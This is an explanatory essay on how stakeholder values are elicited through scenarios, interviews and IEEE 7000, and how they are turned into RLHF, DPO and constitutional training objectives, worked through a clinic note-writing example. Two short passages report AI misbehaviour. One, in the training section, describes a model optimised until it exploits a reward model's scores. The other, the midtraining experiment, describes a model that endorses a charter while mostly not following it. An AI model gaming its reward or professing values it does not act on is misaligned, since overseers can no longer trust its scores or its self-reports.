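# Eliciting stakeholder values for AI systems: scenario methods and their translation into training objectives

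## Values, stakeholders and how a model is trained

In the design of AI systems, value elicitation means asking people what matters to them so that developers can take it into account when deciding how a system should behave. Developers may ask the system's users, or people who do not use it but are affected by it. They often describe a concrete situation and ask what would be right or wrong in it. Developers cannot set values directly in a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, so they have to turn the answers into written rules, then judgements about sample responses, and finally numbers that a training procedure can raise or lower.

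A clinic might buy a language model that listens to medical consultations and writes the notes for patients' files. The clinic wants accurate notes quickly. A patient may care more that a remark about her drinking is not shared with every specialist she sees.

### Values and the people who hold them

*Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, defines a value as what a person or group considers important in life. This includes accuracy and privacy, as well as friendship, clean air and morning tea, which are among the paper's examples. The definition comes from Value Sensitive Design, an approach to building technology around human values that Batya Friedman introduced in the 1990s. Researchers still apply the approach to AI, most recently in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026). Some work in the same tradition, such as *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning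 Analytics Design* (2018), emphasizes ethics and morality. The broad definition is more useful for elicitation because developers need to know that a patient wants to be free of pain, or to read her own file without a dictionary, whether or not these are moral concerns.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines a value more strictly, as a criterion that someone uses in choosing and that is not merely instrumental. A person picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants it to be open and to allow for intimacy, but only intimacy counts as a value. This definition makes values more precise. "Freedom" gives little guidance on how a chatbot should answer a woman who is considering an abortion, whereas anyone can check whether an answer encourages her to make her own choice without pressing an agenda on her. However, the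 definition excludes practical concerns, which are much of what patients talk about.

Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, often leaves values undefined. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 such papers and found that 79% never defined or described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. These figures are rough, because the annotators agreed only about three times in four on whether a paper defined values. They also drew their sample from papers citing four well-known works on training from human feedback, which biases it towards preferences. The substitution matters because a preference is a choice of one option over another, while a value is one of several reasons a person might have for that choice.

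Stakeholders are the people whose values are at issue. A direct stakeholder uses the system or its output, as the doctor does here, and the insurer who reads the note. An indirect stakeholder is affected by the system without using it. The patient is one, and so, more remotely, is her husband, whose temper she mentions to the doctor. Friedman and colleagues used nearly the same example to show how designers overlook indirect stakeholders. Computerised medical records served hospitals, doctors and insurers, with too little regard for patients' privacy. One person can be both kinds of stakeholder, like a nurse who is treated at her own clinic.

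It is hard to say where the group of indirect stakeholders ends. Friedman and colleagues concede that for some designs everyone probably qualifies, and they suggest giving priority to people whom the system affects strongly and to large groups that it affects somewhat. That leaves much to the researchers' judgment. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, object that the definition would also admit bad actors, such as owners of for-profit prisons, to the design process. They argue that the concept gives researchers no grounds for excluding such people, though they do not accuse researchers of inviting them. The grounds therefore have to come from elsewhere and usually go unstated.

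Interviews, surveys and card-sorting exercises all count as elicitation. A scenario prompt is a concrete situation that a participant reads or writes to bring out values. Klingefjord and colleagues showed people questions that a user might ask a chatbot, including one from a parent whose children will not obey. *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (2019) proposed using participatory design fictions for AI. *Understanding Driver Agency in RideSharing* (2024) describes this method as having participants complete an unfinished story, guided by prompts about values. Value Sensitive Design has its own value scenarios, which consider indirect stakeholders and long-term effects. For the clinic, a prompt might read, "A specialist you have never met opens your file and reads everything you said today."

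A specification is a written account of how the system should behave. It can be a small value hierarchy, which is a tree with a value at the top, norms below it and design requirements below those. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) gives the example of privacy, which stakeholders in one setting take to mean three norms: informed consent, confidentiality and the ability to erase one's data. A specification can also be a long public document, like OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

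### Training from preferences

A language model first learns to continue text by training on an enormous collection of documents. This makes it fluent but not very useful as an assistant. For example, an untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then drifted into online gambling law and a convention on plant varieties (Lambert, 2025). Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, covers the method that turns such a model into an assistant. In its basic form, the method has three steps: the model learns to imitate good answers, a second model learns which answers people prefer, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly.

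The raw material of the second step is the preference label, a record that a judge found one of two responses better. From many labels developers fit a reward model, which gives any response a score r. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength, and that A beats B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as e^r gives:

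P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two scores are equal, judges should choose A half the time. If A leads by one point, they should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself.

The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that puts out a single number. Fitting it means adjusting it, over all the labelled pairs, to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

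−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, so most of the correction comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts for this step when it trained InstructGPT, whose training method it later followed for ChatGPT.

In the third step, the policy step ("policy" is the field's word for the model that acts), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The training objective, the quantity that training tries to raise, has a brake built into it:

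average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

Training includes a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities for its responses have moved from the starting model's. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the judgements of the people who gave the labels. If optimisation goes far enough, the language model will produce responses that score well but that those people would dislike.

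The size of β affects the values a trained model expresses, even when the labels and the reward are identical. Lambert derives the ideal solution, in which each response's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). Suppose the starting model leaves the drinking remark out of 1% of notes, and the reward model scores notes without the remark two points higher than notes with it. The ideal trained model then leaves the remark out of about 7% of notes when β is 1, about 36% when β is 0.5, and about 97% when β is 0.25.

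Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the preference labels to train the language model directly, without a separate reward model. If the ideal model is the starting model reweighted by reward, then a response's reward can be calculated from how much more probable the new model makes it than the starting model did. DPO substitutes this expression for the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. However, the resulting loss only favours a wider gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. In practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected response's more than the chosen one's, and some of the lost probability may go to responses that no judge saw.

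Leading models now go through many rounds of training, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference training remains the main way to train for qualities that cannot be checked automatically, which include most values.

### Training from a constitution

Collecting labels from people is slow, and outsiders can learn little about the developers' aims from tens of thousands of labels, even when they are public. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) therefore replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a short list of principles for the model's behaviour, written in natural language, and had a model apply them.

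Their procedure starts with a model trained only to be helpful and a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer. In one example, the prompt asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers had the model criticise its response against a principle, and it pointed to the invasion of privacy and the possible illegality. They then had it rewrite the response, and the new version advised against the break-in. They repeated the critique and revision four times per prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time, and then trained a model to imitate the revisions.

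The method then returns to preference training. The revised model writes two responses to each prompt, and a feedback model selects the better one according to a randomly drawn principle. These choices become the preference labels. Bai and colleagues mixed 182,831 of these AI-generated comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, fitted a reward model to the combined data, and ran reinforcement learning as before.

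"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" says that its principles were chosen in a "fairly ad hoc" way and that a larger set of stakeholders should redo the work. It also reports that adding principles made no significant difference to the harmlessness scores of the revised responses. Those scores measure only harmlessness in general, which many of the 16 principles described in similar words, so such a list could omit a patient's wish for discretion without changing the score.

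In January 2026 Anthropic moved Claude's constitution from standalone principles towards a long document that explains which values Anthropic wants Claude to have and why. Claude uses the document to produce training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic warns readers to expect Claude's behaviour to differ from the document in some ways.

### From a statement to behaviour

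Klingefjord and colleagues divide the work into eliciting values, reconciling them into something that training can optimise, and training the model. To show where a value is lost, the table divides the process more finely and follows the patient's wish through six steps.

| Step | In the clinic's case | The value is present if |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The patient says that a specialist has no need to know about her drinking | someone in the study voices it |
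| Written principle | "Leave out sensitive details that the reader does not need" | a stranger could recover her concern from the wording |
| Selection | The principle competes with many others for a place in the specification | it, or a merged version with the same content, makes the final list |
| Labels | Judges compare notes with and without the remark | they choose the note without it |
| Reward | The reward model scores notes it has not met before | leaving the remark out raises the score, other things equal |
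| Behaviour | The model writes notes on new consultations | it leaves such remarks out more often than it would have without the principle |

Plain preference training skips the second and third steps and turns a person's view directly into a label. With DPO, the reward exists only inside the trained model.

A value can be lost at each step for a different reason. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline in which a language model rewrites people's statements as principles, software groups similar principles, and the language model summarises each group. For general statements of values, the pipeline then keeps the candidates closest to the centre of opinion. Each part is sensible when thousands of statements overlap, but a concern that one patient raised in an unusual way could be grouped under "be concise", or be left off the final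 list because it was unusual.

Preference labels don't record the reason for a choice. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, a user tells a chatbot "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both replies politely ask what this means, and the annotator prefers the longer one. The annotator's written comments explain that the other reply, which asked the user to rephrase "in English", seemed snarky and dismissive. A reward model fitted to the label alone could learn to favour more thorough replies or to avoid dismissive ones. Labels also miss values that rarely come up. If few of the sampled consultations involve anything embarrassing, the data will contain little about discretion, however strongly patients feel about it. Pooling labels from people who disagree loses further information at the reward stage.

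The last step is the easiest to misjudge, because a language model can endorse rules it does not follow. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents describing a fictional charter for assigning ships to trade routes. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, but in conversation both versions described and endorsed the charter about equally. The experiment used a toy world and a much simplified training process, so the percentages will not carry over to a commercial model. It does show that asking a model whether it holds a value is not a reliable test of whether it acts on that value.

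### Omission and survival

The first question about scenario methods is whether they bring out omitted values, meaning values that affected people consider relevant but that the developers' own planning did not list. Researchers can answer this before any model exists, but they need a record of what the developers had planned before anyone asked the public. Without that record, they could mistake a privacy concern raised in a workshop for an omitted value when it was already in the project plan. They also need a comparison with people who answered a plain question, because asking people, with or without a scenario, may be enough to bring out these values.

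The other question, survival, is whether a value is still present once it has been turned into principles, labels, rewards and behaviour. It hardly matters here who supplied the value. An experiment could use a principle the developers wrote themselves, so a successful training run is no evidence that elicitation found anything new. The experiment needs one identifiable value, checks at the steps along the way, tests of behaviour in situations the training data did not cover, and a second model given the same training without that value. Participants in the survey data that Bell and colleagues used asked for an AI that would never give vile or unethical responses, and current models already mostly comply. Without the second model for comparison, a principle to that effect would seem to have worked even if it had no effect on training.

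## Value Sensitive Design and requirements engineering compared as methods

Developers were asking people what a computer system should do long before chatbots existed, and two traditions document methods for doing so. Value Sensitive Design comes from research on human-computer interaction, where researchers wanted to know whom a technology would affect and what those people cared about. Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering concerned with working out what a system must do and recording it precisely enough for someone to build and test. Value Sensitive Design has more ways to find values that developers missed, while requirements engineering is better at making sure a value isn't lost once someone has written it down.

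### How Value Sensitive Design proceeds

Designers who use Value Sensitive Design combine three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, they work out whom the system affects and what a word like "privacy" means in that setting. In the empirical investigation, they interview, survey or observe people. In the technical investigation, they study which features of the technology support or hinder the values at stake. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes 14 methods, and the list has since grown to 17. The investigations have no fixed order, and an interview may lead a team to revisit its definitions.

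Stakeholder analysis is a common starting point. The team lists every group the system might affect, writes down likely benefits and harms for each, and corrects the list as it learns more in the field. For a phone app for bus passengers, this analysis identified the drivers as important indirect stakeholders. Friedman and colleagues also want designers to give reasons for leaving a group out. This partly answers the complaint that such reasons usually go unstated, but it doesn't tell designers which reasons are good.

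The same participant can answer both as a user of a product and as someone affected by another person's use of it. In a study of phone software for monitoring teenagers, people first answered as a parent who used it, then as the parent of a teenager whose friend's parent used it. This is an easy way to get users to think about people who never chose the product.

Another method, value source analysis, distinguishes between the values a project officially supports, the designers' personal values and the stakeholders' values. The designers of a simulation for planning land use and transport leaned towards protecting the environment. Their project had promised to treat environmental and economic concerns even-handedly, so they scheduled regular design reviews to keep their leanings in check. If a team does this analysis before talking to anyone, it will have the record of its own planning that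 it later needs to recognise omitted values.

In a value-oriented interview, the researcher asks whether it is all right for the system to do something, and why or why not. To explore a conflict, the researcher may describe two people who disagree about a feature and ask which one the participant agrees with more. Other questions change one detail at a time. For example, researchers studying online public records asked how comfortable people would be with searches by state, city, zip code, and so on down to a person's first and last name. Someone who favours open records in general may still object when home addresses are involved.

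Researchers then sort the answers with a coding manual, which gives each category a name, a definition and up to three sample answers. The manual for a study of webcams overlooking a public plaza was 36 pages long. An objection that the camera would expose someone's "personal thoughts and feelings" counts as an appeal to privacy under the manual's definition, even if the speaker never uses the word.

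The Envisioning Cards bring similar questions into design meetings. The 32 cards cover stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness (how widely a technology spreads). Each has a title and a picture on the front and a short design activity on the back. *The Role of Engineers in Harmonising Human Values for AI Systems Design* (Umbrello, 2022) recommends the cards to AI teams as a first step, because engineers work mainly under economic pressure and need methods they can add cheaply to their existing work. Designers have also used the cards with other people, and *About VSD*, the research group's own summary, mentions work on national health care systems in East Africa. If only designers use the cards, though, they are guessing what other people value.

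Value scenarios, which Nathan, Klasnja and Friedman introduced in 2007, are stories about a technology in use. Designers had long written scenarios to work out a product's features, but these were typically about its immediate use. A value scenario also covers direct and indirect stakeholders, their values, widespread use, long-term use, indirect effects and effects on the wider system, although a given story may stress some of these over others. One of the two original examples was about avoiding crime while finding one's way through a city. One pedestrian using an app to avoid dangerous streets changes little, but if everyone does, the shops on those streets may lose customers, which would affect shopkeepers who never installed the app.

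Who writes a value scenario affects what it can show about stakeholders' values. In the study of monitoring software, the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, before they talked to any families, to explore what they might build. In a project on phones and safety, homeless young people wrote the scenarios, which therefore contained what they considered important. A later project used those scenarios as prompts in design sessions with homeless young people, service providers and police officers. Designers who write a scenario may notice a value missing from their plan, but they need a stakeholder's own story, or a stakeholder's reaction to theirs, for evidence that anyone holds that value.

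A team can use value dams and flows to sort design options. A dam is an option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose, and the team drops it. Flows are the remaining options that a good share of stakeholders find appealing, and the team builds on them. Researchers used this method with patients who had implanted heart devices. They showed the patients rough mock-ups of ways to secure the devices, including a bracelet and a tattoo that carried a password, and discarded the approaches that patients found objectionable.

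Friedman and colleagues report a working threshold of about 7 to 10% for a dam, and say the right figure is an open research question. The low threshold protects small groups only if enough of their members are in the sample. Among 12 participants, one objector makes up 8% and can block an option. In a survey of 1,000 patients that included 40 with a drinking problem, an option that all 40 strongly opposed could still be adopted, because they make up only 4% of the sample.

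### Use cases, goals and values in requirements engineering

A use case describes, step by step, how someone uses a system to get something done. With the clinic's note-writing model, the doctor starts the recording, the model drafts a note, the doctor corrects and signs it, and the system files it. The analyst also covers exceptions, such as a patient asking the doctor to stop recording. A scenario in this tradition is usually one run through such a sequence with specific details filled in. From these descriptions the analyst derives functional requirements, such as a working stop button, and quality requirements, such as speed and security. The method helps analysts find forgotten steps, but they can easily overlook a patient who never touches the system, because she has no use case of her own.

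Goal models also record the reasons for requirements. The analyst starts with a goal, such as having a complete note soon after each consultation, and asks how the system could achieve it. This produces smaller goals, such as transcribing the speech, picking out what is medically relevant and letting the doctor check the draft. The analyst also asks why anyone wants the note, which leads to a broader goal such as more time for patients. In many versions of the method, the analyst keeps dividing goals until a single person or piece of software can take responsibility for each one. The process also reveals conflicts between goals, such as making the note complete and keeping it discreet. However, the model includes only goals that the analyst thought of or that someone the analyst consulted raised.

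Value-based requirements engineering, which appeared in the 2010s, gives analysts a catalogue of values, motivations and emotions to listen for. The analyst lists hunches from interviews, documents and observation, matches them to the catalogue, and checks them in later conversations. Emotions serve as clues. For example, a clerk who goes quiet whenever access logs come up may be afraid of surveillance. The method is indirect because people find it hard to state their values on request, and because some analysts found it awkward to ask.

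Its developers tried it on software for public health research. The researchers considered collaboration important, yet they rarely shared details of their analyses and showed little trust in other people's abilities. The developers responded with access controls for different roles. Direct questions about values might have revealed only the commitment to collaboration. However, a value recorded in this way is an analyst's interpretation of what someone said or did, and the developers had no similar project without the method to compare with theirs.

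### IEEE 7000

IEEE 7000 makes eliciting values an engineering process with prescribed steps and documents. *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* reports that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers approved the standard in June 2021, after a working group had answered more than a thousand comments on the drafts. It also became an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, in November 2022. The front matter of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) describes the use of IEEE standards as wholly voluntary.

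Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, explain how to apply it. Theirs is an insider's account, since Spiekermann was vice-chair of the working group. The team begins with a concept of operations, a plain description of what the system will do and in what setting. Team members and a broad group of stakeholders, including critics, then answer three questions, each drawn from a theory of ethics:

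- Utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences. Which values would the system help or harm if people used it at scale?
- Virtue ethics is concerned with character. How would the system, at that scale, change the people it affects over the long term?
- Duty ethics is concerned with obligations. Which principles that team members want to preserve in society does the system touch?

The standard encourages a fourth question where the local culture has its own ethical tradition. Participants in three case studies named an average of 16 to 19 values each, and *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* concludes that the theories lead people to look at a technology from different perspectives.

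A facilitator called the Value Lead has to keep the team from starting with a ready-made list of values, partly because such lists omit some values. In 2017, when a user said he was sad, Amazon's Alexa said it wished it had arms to cuddle him, while the assistant from the Russian company Yandex replied that no one had said life was fun. The answers differ in compassion and toughness, and neither value is on the widely accepted lists.

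Lists of values may also steer the people who use them. Students in Vienna analysed a system for tracking elderly customers inside a fashion shop. Those who had read a list that included privacy named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Those who had skipped the list and talked to customers in the shop identified helpfulness. But talking to customers could by itself explain the difference.

Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, recommend that AI teams use both a list of values and elicitation from stakeholders. A list can miss what matters in a particular place, but stakeholders can also fail to mention something important, and the team may not have found the right stakeholders. Their example is a German app that collected health data during the Covid-19 pandemic. Most of the worries scholars raised about such apps fitted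 under values already on the lists. For example, a false sense of security fitted under health, and stigma under fairness. A few, such as the right of association, fitted less well. Elicitation may therefore add fewer new values than details about what familiar values require in a particular case. A study that counts only new values would miss those details.

After the elicitation, the team groups the answers under core values, which are things people want for their own sake, such as privacy. Each core value has value qualities, the specific ways the system could realise or damage it, such as selling recordings of speech. The team then adds further qualities from the law and from philosophy, because stakeholders seldom think of everything. The list becomes more complete, but some of its entries no longer come from the people the team asked.

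Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values against seven criteria. Among other things, stakeholders must agree that the system is good for society, the organisation must not use people merely as a means, and its leaders must be able to accept responsibility for the priorities. For each pairing of a core value with a value quality, the team writes an Ethical Value Requirement and enters it in a Value Register. Spiekermann and Winkler advise concrete wording, with measurable thresholds where possible. For informed consent, for example, the information should be instantly accessible and understandable to a layperson. Some requirements fall on the organisation. For example, if the shop's app has a button for calling staff, the shop has to hire enough staff to answer. The rest go through a risk analysis, from which engineers derive system requirements.

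### The value hierarchy

Ibo van de Poel's value hierarchy, from *Translating values into design requirements* (2013), connects Value Sensitive Design with requirements engineering. Interviews elicit the value at the top of the hierarchy, and engineers can implement and measure the requirements at the bottom.

One of Van de Poel's examples is housing for hens. He also used it in a lecture reported in the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018). The value is animal welfare, and one norm under it is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements under that norm include at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen, which is less than a sheet of A4 paper, and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area. Someone in the audience asked whether a designer who cared about animal welfare should be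 designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question was important but said his approach didn't cover it. Each step in a hierarchy can therefore be sound even when the value, taken seriously, would rule out the design it starts from.

Designers can also read the hierarchy upwards by asking what each requirement is for. Suppose the clinic's existing plan limits notes to 200 words. The limit is meant to let doctors read notes quickly, which serves efficiency. A team can use this method to infer the values behind a plan that never mentions any, which gives them the baseline they need to test for omitted values.

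The difficult step comes just below the top, where designers must decide what a value means. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, shows that three conceptions of privacy lead to different health apps. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, users must be able to decide who sees what and to change their minds. If it means contextual integrity, information should travel only where the norms of the setting allow, such as from patient to doctor but not on to an employer.

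Designers who understand privacy as secrecy would favour leaving the patient's remark about her drinking out of every note. Those who understand it as control would ask her what to do with it. Those who understand it as contextual integrity might let a doctor who prescribes her drugs see the remark but keep it from a physiotherapist. If she only ticked "privacy" on a form, her answer would support any of the three. The Delft report therefore proposes a fourth level in the hierarchy, where designers would state which conception they have chosen.

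Stakeholders can draw up their own hierarchies. Van de Poel suggested comparing them to find the level at which people disagree, because two patients may share a value and a norm and differ only over a number. For AI, *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* traces respect for autonomy through to requirements for a robot that helps elderly people, and Umbrello and van de Poel do the same with avoiding harm for the Covid app. These hierarchies illustrate the reasoning, but nobody has used them to test whether the finished systems respected the values.

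### The clinic's system in both traditions

Suppose the clinic asks a team to specify its note-writing model. A team using Value Sensitive Design lists the stakeholders, including patients and their families, and notes that the clinic's own plan mentions accuracy and speed. Then it writes a value scenario:

> Five years from now, every clinic in the region uses the system. Ana once told her doctor that she drinks more when her husband loses his temper. When she sees a physiotherapist about her knee, he has read the remark and asks how things are at home. Ana tells her sister, who decides not to mention her own sleeping pills to anyone. Doctors notice that their notes are getting longer and that patients are telling them less.

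The team reads this to 40 patients and asks whether it is all right that the physiotherapist saw the remark, and why. One man says the physiotherapist should know about his knee but not his marriage. The team codes his answer as privacy. A woman says the remark should stay in the file because a hospital once gave her a drug that reacts badly with alcohol. The team codes her answer as safety.

The team then offers three designs. Six patients, or 15%, strongly object to notes that show everything to every reader, so that option is a value dam. No patients strongly object to approving each note before the clinic files it, but the option draws little enthusiasm. Twenty-nine patients like notes that show sensitive remarks only to readers who need them, so that design is the value flow. The team hands over a list of stakeholders, coded quotations, one rejected design and one favoured design. It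 has not yet decided which readers count as needing a sensitive remark, or how often the system may get this wrong.

A team following IEEE 7000 puts its three questions to a similar group. On consequences, someone predicts that patients will start to hold things back. On character, a doctor worries that colleagues will listen less carefully once a machine is listening for them. On duties, a nurse says that a confidence is a confidence. The team groups and ranks the answers, and one entry in its Value Register might look like this:

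| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Core value | Privacy |
| Value quality | Discretion towards later readers of the file |
| Ethical Value Requirement | Readers see a sensitive remark only if it bears on the care they give |
| Threshold | A panel of clinicians and patients finds a breach in at most 1 of 200 sampled notes |
| Organisational measure | The clinic appoints someone to handle complaints about notes |
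| System requirement | The system marks sensitive remarks and hides them from roles outside an approved list; anyone who prescribes drugs can see remarks about alcohol |

An engineer can build and test this. The Value Sensitive Design team could produce something similar by applying a value hierarchy to its quotations. But the entry no longer contains the man's distinction between his knee and his marriage, which would help a tester decide a borderline case, such as a remark about work stress in a file on back pain. This loss matters more for language models, because they can learn from reasons as well as rules.

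Value scenarios and the utilitarian question both make people imagine the system in wide use, and in this example both bring out the fear that patients will tell their doctors less. An ordinary use case would have brought out that fear or the wish for discretion only if the doctor or the clinic had raised it.

### Where the methods differ

The middle column of the table covers requirements engineering without the additions of IEEE 7000.

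| | Value Sensitive Design | Use cases and goal models | IEEE 7000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asked | Direct and indirect stakeholders; designers about their own values | Mainly the client, users and experts on the work | The project team and a broad group of stakeholders |
| What prompts them | Interview questions, value scenarios, cards, sketches, mock-ups | Tasks, sequences of steps, "how" and "why" questions about goals | A concept of operations and three questions from ethical theories |
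| What is recorded | Coded quotations, definitions of values, rejected and favoured options | Functional and quality requirements, diagrams of goals | Ranked core values and a Value Register |
| How conflicts are handled | Dams and flows, discussion, redesign | Negotiation and setting of priorities, often with the client deciding | Ranking against seven criteria |
| Can a requirement be traced to a person's statement? | From value to quotation, yes; from requirement to value, only if the team adds a hierarchy | To a goal, and often to whoever asked for it | To a core value; to someone's words only if the team keeps them |

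Traceability in IEEE 7000 begins with values. IEEE (2021) describes it as running through the operational concept, value propositions and "value dispositions", the system features that enable or inhibit a value. To find out whether a particular patient's concern reached the requirements, a team has to add the link from her statement to the core value. This takes little effort, since a researcher using a coding manual has already filed the quotation under a category. Joining the coding manual to the Value Register would complete the chain from statement to requirement without a new method.

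The ways the two methods handle conflicts are harder to compare, because designers use dams and flows to choose between designs but use the ranking in IEEE 7000 to choose between values. Van de Poel describes four ways of dealing with two values that conflict. Designers can put both on a common scale and look for the best total, set a minimum for each, reinterpret one of them so that the conflict goes away, or invent a design that avoids it. The register entry above is an example of reinterpretation. Reading "keep remarks about alcohol private" as "show them only to people who prescribe" removes the conflict with drug safety. With a ranking alone, the team would have put one value above the other and might never have looked for a rule that served both.

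### The dispute over ethical theory

Value Sensitive Design has drawn opposing criticisms. As Van de Poel reports, Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that it has no normative basis, meaning no theory of which values deserve support. A year later, Borning and Muller objected that it relies too much on universal values. The first criticism matters in practice because some people consider it important to treat others differently based on race or gender, and an interviewer can record that view as faithfully as a wish for privacy.

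Van de Poel replies that designers should pursue values that there are good reasons to pursue, which they can establish by deliberating with others. They should also be open to values that no stakeholder mentioned. He doesn't want to tie the method to one moral theory, because designers may be uncertain about morality and work among people who disagree about it. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves a good deal of power with whoever runs the deliberation. It can also lead designers to drop a value they elicited. If only moral values count, they might exclude a patient's wish to read her own file without looking up medical terms.

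The three ethical theories in IEEE 7000 mainly help people think of values, and don't supply the missing theory for choosing between conflicting answers. A utilitarian might keep Ana's remark in every note because it could one day save her life, while someone reasoning from duty might remove it because she spoke in confidence. That choice is left to the ranking, where a Kantian rule against using people merely as a means is considered alongside the organisation's business mission and its leaders' personal principles. The theories may well be useful as prompts, but they leave a team in much the same position as Van de Poel's deliberation does when it has to justify the final list.

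### From values to working systems

A different criticism is that Value Sensitive Design identifies values but gives developers little help building them into a system. *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* (Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) argues that it has no concrete mechanism for turning values into system properties and does little once the system is in use. The paper also argues that the dams and flows method adds up people's responses without accounting for differences in power. Spiekermann and Winkler likewise find that Value Sensitive Design lacks a process companies could follow consistently.

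The value hierarchy is one answer. Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot (2023) offer another, for chatbots, in *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework*. They observe that technical staff often don't know what to do with the results of a design workshop. In their framework, developers and stakeholders together produce three design documents that are meant to record people's values and be directly useful in building the chatbot. They had not yet evaluated the framework when they published it.

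Van de Poel concedes much of the criticism. He finds few good examples of projects that followed several values from start to finish and then evaluated the result, and no good method for checking whether a design embeds the values its makers intended. On the engineering side, *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) likewise lists the difficulty of measuring how ethical a system is among the open challenges. A complete Value Register shows that a team considered discretion and set a threshold for it, but not that patients are better off, and neither tradition has much evidence yet on whether they are.

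Requirements engineering tends to favour the client, who pays for the work, and functions that engineers can test. Herrmann and colleagues point out that the standard model of software quality lists properties such as security and safety but not the values they serve, such as privacy and health. A system can have the listed properties and still fail some of its users, as when a simplified interface scores well on usability but leaves out information that people with particular needs depend on.

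Defenders can point to IEEE 7000, which includes a wide range of stakeholders and allows organisational requirements as well as technical ones. Its ranking also takes account of laws and human rights. Spiekermann and Winkler expect this to move privacy back up the list in the fashion shop, even if stakeholders had put helpfulness first. This protects values that a law or charter already names. But IEEE 7000 ranks core values by their importance to the organisation, so a value that no law or charter names depends largely on the executives' goodwill, and omitted values are likely to be of this kind.

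### Requirements for a learned model

In conventional software, engineers can assign a requirement to a component. If one module handles passwords and another prints invoices, they know where to look when an invoice is wrong. A language model has no separate module for discretion, and any discretion it shows comes from billions of parameters that training has adjusted together.

Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary tax office that trains a neural network to pick out returns for closer inspection. To keep the network free of bias, the designers remove ethnicity from the data, along with postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The network may still pick up prejudice from past decisions by human inspectors or from unrepresentative data. Even if the designers fix these problems too, and so meet every requirement they can assign to a part of the system,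 the network may behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote and nobody can find by inspecting it.

Umbrello and van de Poel propose including fairness in what the network optimises, releasing the system in small steps, and monitoring and redesigning it throughout its use. They had in mind systems that keep learning from their surroundings. Most language models stay fixed between updates, but developers update them often, and a value present in one version can be missing from the next.

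Teams can still assign requirements to the software, documents, people and tests around a model. In the clinic, ordinary software can hide marked remarks from the physiotherapist, and engineers can test that software in the usual way. The model still has to classify which remarks are sensitive. The team can assign the requirement for that classification to the written principle, to the people who label examples, and to a test on sampled notes. An auditor could then trace a patient's concern from her interview to the principle, the labels and the test, but could not identify the part of the model that fulfils it. The evidence that the model meets the requirement is therefore a measured rate, such as one breach in 200 notes, which the clinic has to measure again after every update.

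## Controlled comparisons of what different prompts bring out

To find out what a value scenario adds to a plain question, researchers have to give different prompts to similar people, or to the same people at different times, and compare the answers. Few have done this for AI systems or other digital products, and most of them asked people about harms rather than values. The two overlap, since someone who worries that a system will leak her diagnosis evidently cares about privacy. But a list of harms leaves out what people hope a system will do for them.

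### Product roadmaps and ethical questions

*The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) reports the most detailed comparison of values. Over two semesters, 71 master's students in information systems planned one of three products: an app for bike couriers delivering restaurant food, a smart teddy bear for young children, or a telemedicine platform that a start-up was developing. Thirty-six students worked alone and the other 35 formed 18 teams, producing 54 sets of answers.

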